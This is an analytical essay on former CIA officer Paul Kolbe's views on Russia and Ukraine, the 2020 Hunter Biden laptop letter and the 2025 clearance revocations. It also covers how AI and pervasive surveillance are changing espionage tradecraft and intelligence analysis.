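Kolbe said Russia's red lines came from history, identity, respect and the Kremlin's hold on power. He named Georgia, Ukraine and Crimea as places where crossing historical borders "will create war". Nine months later Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia had already fought Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, so his warning was only partly a prediction. Still, Kolbe saw that Ukraine mattered to Putin as part of Russian identity, which would make it hard to trade away.

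He also wanted Washington to devote far more intelligence resources to Russia, which he guessed received a tiny share compared with terrorism. At the same time, he wanted it to build relationships and institutional ties that might be useful under a later government. The Elbe Group was a small example of such a tie.

### The interview of February 2022

The interview with Kolbe that Harvard Kennedy School published on the Ukraine crisis is undated. He almost certainly gave it before the invasion on 24 February 2022, since a photo caption mentions Russian forces massing on the border that month and he spoke of war as still preventable. He once referred to "this invasion" as if it had begun, but otherwise spoke of it as a threat.

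Kolbe thought the United States had to be involved. He argued that Russia was trying to use force to dictate the alliances of Ukraine, an independent country, and that the United States could not ignore this if it claimed to stand for democracy. A war could also spread, disrupt energy supplies and push up inflation. He compared Russia to a boxer holding a fist in someone's face while a man behind him insists that nothing is happening.

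Kolbe traced Putin's motives to the Soviet collapse, when Putin watched everything he was loyal to fall apart, and to the chaos that followed. Many Russians blame the West for that chaos. Kolbe thought they were wrong, because Western governments had spent billions of dollars trying to help Russia become a stable democracy. The Kremlin came to see democracy itself as a threat, and even the Peace Corps as part of an anti-Kremlin plot.

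Kolbe described part of Putin's history wrongly, or at least loosely. He said that Putin served in the KGB's Second Chief Directorate and was in East Germany when both the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union fell. Putin did work early in his career for the Second Chief Directorate, which handled counterintelligence inside the Soviet Union, but he served in Dresden with the First Chief Directorate, which ran foreign intelligence. He had returned to Leningrad by 1990, the year before the Soviet Union dissolved. The error does little to weaken Kolbe's argument, since Putin did see East Germany collapse at first hand.

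Kolbe said Russian leaders felt that the West had lied to them and that NATO endangered them. He described their resentment as bitter and important, but said that NATO did not threaten Russia and that Ukraine certainly did not. He also mentioned that many experts believed the Kremlin was using aggression to hide its mishandling of COVID-19 and a weak economy.

Kolbe did not rank these motives, although which one mattered most to Putin would affect any negotiation. If Putin mainly feared NATO, a promise to keep Ukraine out of the alliance might have satisfied him, but it would do little if he feared a democratic Ukraine or thought that Ukraine belonged with Russia. Kolbe's emphasis on history and identity suggests that such a promise would probably not have been enough.

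Kolbe said that recent polls, which he did not name, showed no popular demand for a war of choice, and that the idea bewildered some Russian military commentators. Even if he was right, the lack of public demand did not prevent the war. His remark about the iceberg a year earlier helps explain why, since an elite can share its leader's grievances and go along with his war without having demanded it.

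When the interviewer asked whether Putin might negotiate, Kolbe said he didn't know, but he believed there was room for a set of agreements that would keep Europe stable for decades. He praised the Biden administration's handling of the crisis. He said some earlier administrations had ignored the problem and others had tried to sideline Russia, which he called "a fundamental mistake". He did not say which administrations he meant or what they should have offered Moscow instead.

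### What the war has shown

Kolbe told the interviewer that an invasion was not inevitable, because leaders can change their minds even at the last moment. He never predicted that Putin would hold back, so the invasion does not disprove his claim. Von Twickel (2024), in *The World Missed the Warning of 2014*, recalled that US officials confidently predicted the attack, while senior Kremlin officials looked surprised at a televised meeting three days before it. Their surprise could mean that Putin had not fully decided, or that he had decided and told almost nobody.

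The American warnings also support Kolbe's contrast with Crimea. The West had not foreseen the 2014 takeover, partly because Russia already had troops at its naval base there, but this time the West was on alert. Kolbe hoped that good warning and a mix of incentives and penalties would prevent war, but they did not. A year earlier he had argued that sanctions and expulsions had failed to slow Russian hacking, and he never explained why the threat of penalties should work better against an invasion. He may have had in mind that the sanctions threatened in 2022 were much heavier.

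Kolbe's best judgement was that Putin would want to negotiate from a position of strength and might think that occupying parts of Ukraine would provide it. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Belarus and Turkey between February and April 2022, while Russian troops were on Ukrainian soil. According to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), people still dispute what the two sides discussed and why the talks failed. By late 2022, the Biden administration was applying the same logic to Ukraine, arming it to strengthen its position in any negotiation.

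Later talks went no better. Konończuk (2025), in *Russia’s maximalism vs Ukraine’s struggle for existence*, wrote that Moscow had kept its maximal goals and was using the negotiations promoted by President Trump as a tactic. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine needs military aid, not mediators in negotiations*, Nico Lange, a former adviser at the German defence ministry, dismissed the 2025 talks as "negotiation theatre" and said that only more military aid to Kyiv could get Putin to negotiate seriously. Konończuk works at a Warsaw think tank and Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency, so neither is neutral, but the talks clearly failed.

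Kolbe was therefore right that Putin would seek strength first but, on the evidence so far, too hopeful about what would follow. A leader may want a strong position to strike a good bargain, or he may use talks to demand what his army has not won. Kolbe's phrase about forcing others "to accommodate to his will" allows for such demands, but his belief in a broad European settlement depended on Putin wanting a bargain.

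He also said that, after an initial surge of patriotism, the costs of a full-scale war could begin the end of Putin's regime. More than four years later, Putin was still in power and still fighting. The political scientist Paul D'Anieri judged that Ukraine was raising Russia's costs even if it was not winning (Warren, 2026, *Ukraine-Russia expert says Ukraine may not be winning*). Ukrainian forces were attacking refineries, fuel depots and the tankers that supply the Russian army. *Spring Sprung Russia-Style, Drones Near and Far, An American General in Ukraine* (Korshak, 2026) reported that Russia's spring offensive had also begun badly, and attributed this to better weather and the density of Ukrainian drones.

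Battlefield losses do not show how secure Putin is at home, though. Kolbe gave no date and said only that the war "could" have this effect, so his forecast may yet come true. His 2021 description of Russia as resilient has so far proved more accurate. If he was also right that much of the system shares Putin's outlook, the conflict might continue after this regime ends.

### Kolbe's later comments on Ukraine

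Kolbe visited Ukraine several times during the war with delegations from The Cipher Brief. His *Intel Report from Ukraine as it launches Counteroffensive*, which seems to date from 2023, described a trip built around an economic and security forum in Kyiv. Kolbe wrote that officials, business people and civic groups had all conveyed unity and a determination to win. He dated the start of the war to 2014, when Russia invaded Crimea.

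He also gave an interview in Kyiv for The Cipher Brief's podcast episode *What's Really Happening in Ukraine*, about whether press coverage matched what he saw there. These visits fit the support for Ukraine he had expressed before the invasion. It is unclear whether the war changed his mind about negotiation.

### The Hunter Biden letter

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. The newspaper reported that he had left the laptop at a Delaware repair shop. It had obtained a copy of the hard drive from Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer. Some of the emails concerned Hunter Biden's work for Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company.

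Five days later Kolbe and 50 other former officials signed *Public Statement on the Hunter Biden Emails* (Clapper, Hayden, Panetta and colleagues, 2020). Nine more former intelligence officers supported it anonymously. The signers wrote that the emails' arrival had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and had no evidence of Russian involvement, but that their experience made them "deeply suspicious". Kolbe signed under his former CIA titles.

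The signers argued that the case was consistent with Russia's aims and methods. They wrote that Russia wanted to damage Joe Biden's candidacy and had hacked and leaked Democratic emails in 2016. According to press reports and cybersecurity experts, Russians had also broken into Burisma's email in late 2019. Andriy Derkach, a Ukrainian politician whom the US Treasury had identified as a Russian agent, had given Giuliani material about the Bidens. The signers cited reports that Russian intelligence had targeted Giuliani and that the FBI was investigating, but they could not say whether the reports were accurate.

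These were good reasons for suspicion, but they did not show that Russia was a more likely source than the repair shop, which the signers did not discuss. Kolbe's own guide for chief executives recommends comparing sources and testing assumptions, and the letter fell short of that advice. His knowledge of Russia qualified him to say what its spies usually do, but not where this laptop had been.

John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, said before the letter came out that no intelligence supported a Russian link. The FBI told Congress, in what CNN (2020) called a carefully worded letter, that it had "nothing to add" to his statement. The FBI neither repeated Ratcliffe's conclusion nor gave one of its own, so its reply was weaker than the confirmation Republicans later claimed. But Ratcliffe had access to secret reporting, while the signers relied on public sources.

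### The critics and the signers' defence

*The Hunter Biden Statement* (2023), a report by Republican staff of the House Judiciary and Intelligence Committees, called the letter a political operation to help Biden win. Michael Morell, the former acting CIA director who organised the letter, testified that he had no plan to write anything until Antony Blinken, then a Biden campaign adviser, contacted him about the story. Morell said he had wanted both to warn the public about Russia and to help Biden. In an email seeking signatures, he wrote that the letter would give Biden "a talking point" for the coming debate.

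Biden cited the letter on 22 October, telling viewers that 50 former intelligence officials had called the accusation a Russian plan. He left out the letter's caveats, as did a Politico headline calling the story "Russian disinfo". Morell later testified that he had guessed politicians would omit the caveats but had hoped journalists would not. By the time he testified, he accepted that the emails were authentic and said he would have to write the letter differently. He still suspected that Russia had played a role, but did not know of one.

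A second Republican report, the House Judiciary and Intelligence Committees' *The Intelligence Community 51* (2024), disclosed that Morell and at least one other signer had CIA contracts when the letter appeared. One CIA employee complained at the time that it would not help the agency in the long run.

*House Republicans Lack Evidence to Substantiate Latest CIA Conspiracy Theory* (2024), a response by Democratic staff of the House Judiciary and Intelligence committees, reports that all seven signers whom investigators had interviewed said they wanted to alert Americans to possible interference. Only Morell said he had also meant to help Biden. The CIA's review board had cleared the letter as free of secrets, a routine step for former officers. The signers also argued that Russia could still have been involved even if the emails were authentic, because Russian operations often spread true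 material, as they did in 2016.

That last point is correct, and it is why the signers wrote "information operation" rather than "disinformation". It also makes their suspicion very hard to disprove, since real and forged emails would both fit it. The Republican case is strongest against Morell, who knew how the campaign would use the letter, and weaker against the signers as a group. Marc Polymeropoulos, who wrote the first draft, testified that Morell had mentioned a request from someone in "the Biden world" but had not said who.

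Kolbe's role in the 2020 letter is largely unknown. *The Hunter Biden Statement* names him only in its list of signers, so it does not show who recruited him or whether he saw the email about a talking point. The committees asked all 51 signers for documents and testimony, but Kolbe was not among the seven they had interviewed by June 2024. It is also unclear whether he has testified to Congress on any other subject.

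### The 2025 clearance order

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to revoke "any current or active clearances" held by the 49 surviving signers and by John Bolton, his former national security adviser. *Holding Former Government Officials Accountable for Election Interference* (2025), in the Federal Register, lists Kolbe 24th. Trump accused the signers of coordinating with the Biden campaign and deliberately using the prestige of the intelligence agencies to manipulate an election. He also asked for a report within 90 days on any further misconduct and discipline.

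The accusation covers all the signers, although the published evidence of contact with the campaign concerns Morell and a few helpers. It is also unclear whether Kolbe had a clearance to lose. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for eight of the signers, told Tucker (2025, *Trump moves to revoke clearances of ex-intel officials who signed letter*) that he doubted many still held one. He called the order largely a message to Trump's supporters and offered to sue for any client who wanted to challenge it, arguing that even a president must follow the rules on due process. Agencies normally investigate each person before revoking a clearance, and a Clinton-era order entitles people found ineligible to a detailed explanation.

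## AI, data and surveillance: what they change in spying and analysis

Kolbe does not appear to have published a developed position on artificial intelligence. He has commented on open sources and China's appetite for data, and mentioned AI once in passing. Other former CIA officers have argued at length about whether spies can still work under cover and how much of the job AI should do. Some of Kolbe's older views are relevant to that argument, though he did not have AI in mind when he wrote about them.

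### Kolbe's remarks on technology

In 2021 Kolbe urged people entering intelligence and security work to learn how "evolving technologies, geopolitics and social issues" would affect their organisations. "Stasis is fatal," he told Henriquez. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify which technologies matter or what an agency should change.

Early in 2022, when the Biden administration was declassifying intelligence on Russia's preparations for war, Kolbe told Harvard Kennedy School that social media posts and commercial satellite images confirmed what Washington was saying. Satellite images can show where an army is, but not what its commander will decide. In CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, Emily Harding judges that the easy availability of such posts and images probably encouraged the administration to release more of its own intelligence. The disclosures did not stop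 the invasion, but Harding thinks they helped discredit Russian pretexts and rally Ukraine's allies.

Kolbe made his one direct remark on AI in June 2023, after news that China ran a listening station in Cuba. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Chinese spies in Cuba?* (2023), that Chinese hacking was far more dangerous than the station, and that China was also gathering vast stores of public and commercial data "to feed their work on artificial intelligence".

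Kolbe did not explain what the data would do for China. Large amounts of text can improve a general AI model, while travel and phone records can help identify a spy. Harding quotes advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, who warned that commercial data now covers nearly everyone and includes information so sensitive that collecting it once required targeted spying.

Kolbe said the United States had "no technological silver bullet" against Chinese listening posts. He recommended teaching companies and universities to protect themselves, and having the FBI and intelligence agencies unmask and arrest spies. These measures would help against theft but would not stop a foreign buyer from purchasing Americans' data legally.

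The undated podcast episode *Talking Russia with the CIA's Former Eurasian Bureau Chief* presented Kolbe as a reminder of the people who work on the ground alongside satellites and software. In May 2025, he praised the reform of Ukraine's military intelligence, according to the Kyiv Security Forum's *The global scale of Ukrainian intelligence community operation is impressive* (2025).

### How surveillance exposes an undercover officer

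Ubiquitous technical surveillance is the constant recording of people's movements and contacts by cameras, phones, biometric checks and commercial data. An officer travelling under a false name first encounters it at the border. Biometric passports tie a name to a body, so someone who has entered a country under one name risks discovery if they return under another. Harding notes that an alias also looks unconvincing without decades of social media behind it, and that a border guard can use Google Maps to quiz a traveller on the route to a supposed childhood school.

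The next danger is the journey to meet a source. Officers traditionally take a surveillance detection route, a long planned trip meant to reveal anyone following them. The Soufan Center's *Traditional Espionage Challenged by Ubiquity of Emerging Technologies* (2021) explains that this no longer gives much assurance, because street cameras, number-plate readers and internet-connected cars can record the whole trip without anyone following the officer. A meeting place without cameras is little use if cameras film the roads leading to it.

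Leaving the phone at home does not solve the problem, because a phone that suddenly goes inactive also attracts attention. Officers have to establish an ordinary pattern of life and keep to it all the time, which the Soufan Center calls incredibly difficult.

The CIA has already lost sources to these methods. NBC News' *The old way of spying has become obsolete, says one expert* recounts how Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, used phone location data to find people who were meeting American officers. In Milan, a prosecutor used phone records to identify the CIA officers who had kidnapped a cleric.

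AI makes the recordings much easier to search. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, makes this point in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He explains that nearly all surveillance data is innocent, and security services lacked the staff to find the few traces of espionage in it. Software can now do much of that work. Harding describes a service that starts with one image of a suspected officer meeting a source, then uses AI to find everywhere the officer has been over ten years and everyone the officer met. That one meeting could then endanger sources from the officer's whole career. Few services are likely to have ten years of footage from several countries, but a service with only its own capital's cameras could still do great damage.

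Disguise is also becoming less reliable. Station HYPO's *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide* (2025), a repost of a column by the journalist David Ignatius, describes how Aaron Brown, then a CIA case officer, warned colleagues in 2018 that computers would recognise people by their walk. One colleague called the warning "threat porn". In May 2025 a study reported that FarSight, a system that combines face, body and gait, could verify a person's identity at up to 1,000 metres with 83 per cent accuracy, or 65 per cent with the face obscured. Checking whether someone is a particular person is easier than picking a stranger out of a city, but it is enough to threaten an officer whom the local service already suspects.

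### Whether cover can survive

Duyane Norman spent 27 years at the CIA, worked on a special project about the future of espionage, and retired in 2019. In 2021 he told NBC News that the idea of a "globally dispersed cadre of undercover officers" was obsolete. He had earlier said that the foundations of espionage "have been shattered", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *CIA troubled as biometric tracking and digital footprints pull spies*.

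Norman argues that everyone leaves a trail of data, which he calls "digital dust", and that a growing number of devices collect it. A cover story once needed some false paperwork and someone to answer the telephone, but now it has to match years of recorded movements and contacts, and any deviation can give the officer away. Norman respects the skill of American hackers but doubts they can alter enough records to keep up.

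NBC News called Norman an outlier among his colleagues. Many of them said the agencies could fake digital dust and that American services were the best at using cyber tools to help human spies. John Brennan, the former CIA director, said human intelligence was "not dead" but that officers had to be much more careful.

Norman's examples are the weakest part of his case. He cited the 2010 killing of a Hamas official in Dubai, where police traced the suspected Israeli team in less than a month, and the 2018 attempt by Russians to poison a former intelligence officer in Britain. He considered both teams' methods solid. But each attack gave investigators a victim, a place, a date and a strong reason to examine every camera nearby, none of which they get from a quiet conversation with a source. Successful operations also stay secret, so the public record makes failure look more common than it is.

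Betrayal, as well as technology, contributed to the CIA's losses. NBC News reported that as many as 20 informants were executed after China compromised the system the agency used to contact them. A CIA turncoat helped China compromise it. That case fits Kolbe's view that "only spies catch spies", though he gave no figures. He had also left the CIA by 2015, before AI-assisted searching had matured, so his experience may be a poor guide to how often cameras catch spies today.

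Norman admits that he has no perfect replacement, but he thinks American companies abroad should do some of the collecting. Their employees leave as much digital dust as anyone else, but they can travel under their own names and do real jobs, so there is less of a cover story for it to contradict. Kolbe's guide for chief executives weighs against this idea, because it presents corporate intelligence as protection against legal and reputational trouble, which a firm caught spying for Washington would face. Kolbe was discussing what companies do for themselves, though, not what they might do for the CIA.

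### Whether AI makes human sources more valuable

Ignatius expects field spies to become rare. Mulligan thinks that AI will make them more valuable, and he gives three reasons.

Once, only countries with space programmes had good satellite images, but now anyone can order a commercial picture that shows objects about 30 centimetres across. Mulligan expects AI to make other technical collection similarly cheap, and when every rival has it, nobody gains much of a lead. He compares this with betting on horses, where a few gamblers grew rich in the 1980s by using statistics. Once every serious gambler had the same data, the remaining advantage came from judgement that the data did not capture. For a spy agency, that advantage would be information that rivals can't collect by machine, such as a leader's intentions or files on a computer with no network connection.

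Mulligan also expects AI to flood electronic channels with falsehoods. If a government generated ten fake telephone calls for every real one that matters, an eavesdropper would hear them all without knowing which to believe. A human source might not know what was said but could confirm that a particular call took place, so the intercept and the source together would be far more useful than either alone.

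The last argument is about contact with the source. A convincing fake voice or video makes it hard to know who sent a message, and Mulligan thinks AI may also weaken encryption. Two older methods avoid both problems because neither needs an electronic message at the moment of exchange. In a dead drop, one person leaves an item in a hidden place for another to collect. In a brush pass, two people exchange something as they walk past each other.

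These arguments mostly concern how valuable human intelligence would be, rather than how much of it the CIA could get. Mulligan accepts that surveillance will become harsher. He foresees small drones following every known officer, and software that flags a possible brush pass and identifies the passer-by. But he argues that even an excellent system can't tell a spy's discarded paper cup, with a memory card glued inside, from ordinary litter. A service can, however, investigate every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. Mulligan concludes that good cover will matter more than ever, and that more officers should work without diplomatic posts.

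Norman complains that technology has destroyed good cover. He and Mulligan can both be right, since human secrets may become more valuable because fewer officers can reach them. Mulligan allows for this, as his economic argument still holds if the supply falls. But the higher value would not much help an agency that could no longer meet its sources safely.

Mulligan also warns that a dishonest agent could train an AI model on his past reports and have it invent plausible new ones, with forged documents to match. He suggests using AI to catch such people, and cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Drones could check whether agents work where they say they do. Agencies would then use people and machines to check each other, which can work if the two make different mistakes but fails if an adversary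 feeds both the same false information.

AI could coach officers. Mulligan imagines a secure language model that reads an agent's file and suggests how to phrase a request, which objections to expect and even what to wear. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US technology policy group, calls AI both an existential challenge to traditional human intelligence and a rare opportunity. Mulligan said in Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* that human intelligence would need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future.

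Kolbe would probably accept much of Mulligan's conclusion. He has called for more penetration of adversaries' secret systems, including by human sources, and warned executives against relying on one source. But he has not argued that AI raises the value of spies. He told companies that useful raw intelligence was "freely and widely available", which is close to Mulligan's starting point but led him to different advice. Cheap data helps a company with no intelligence team a lot, but it gives the CIA less of a lead because its rivals can buy the same data.

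### AI in analysis

The CIA already uses generative AI tools on its top secret systems, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Lakshmi Raman, the agency's AI chief, said at a university summit in April 2025 that she could imagine AI assistants helping analysts to read reports from thousands of sources, with a human still involved. Harding sees great value in a system that can summarise ten years of a leader's speeches in ten minutes, but great danger in one that falsely reports preparations for a coup.

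Rachel Grunspan, a retired CIA officer who directed the agency's Digital Futures office, wants to go much further. In *Emergent Intelligence*, which appeared in the same journal as Mulligan's article, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) proposed replacing the intelligence cycle, the model that Kolbe recommends to executives. Teams of people and AI systems would carry out all the cycle's steps at once, using shared, continuously updated data.

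They describe the change in three phases. AI first automates routine work while officers check its output. It then becomes a collaborator that combines sources and helps develop hypotheses. In the final phase, it monitors world events, helps plan influence operations and looks for chances to change an adversary's behaviour. People still make the final decisions and are responsible for ethics.

Grunspan and her colleagues argue that the old cycle is too slow for the volume of data and the speed of events. They acknowledge that their plan depends on substantial advances in AI, but AI is advancing quickly. More seriously, they give no example of an intelligence failure that their system would have prevented.

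According to Harding, Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack at least a year earlier, and an analyst noticed months in advance that a Hamas exercise matched it. Officials did not believe the evidence. Faster collection would not have changed that, but an AI system that kept challenging the official view might have helped. Kolbe makes the same point with his story about MacArthur.

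The plan is also vague about control. Grunspan and her colleagues want AI to detect and exploit opportunities "autonomously", and they want teams to act without referring decisions upwards. They also promise human oversight, but requiring a person to approve each action will slow the system down, and without that requirement people may learn of a mistake too late. In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps". Unless the system labels such data clearly, an analyst could mistake it for a report from a source.

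Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that the plan blurs the line between analysing events and promoting a policy or operation. A team that designs an operation to influence a foreign government and then judges whether it worked has a reason to conclude that it did.

Kolbe's guide gives little support for replacing the intelligence cycle. A system that constantly searches all available data could skip the step he considered most important, deciding what question to ask. AI could still speed up the cycle.

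Kolbe did not object to using intelligence to influence people, either. In his story of the executive who recovered stolen money, the private firm's findings supported both a legal case and an influence campaign. The executive set the questions, made the decisions and tracked the results himself. Grunspan and her colleagues would give much of that work to the team and its software.
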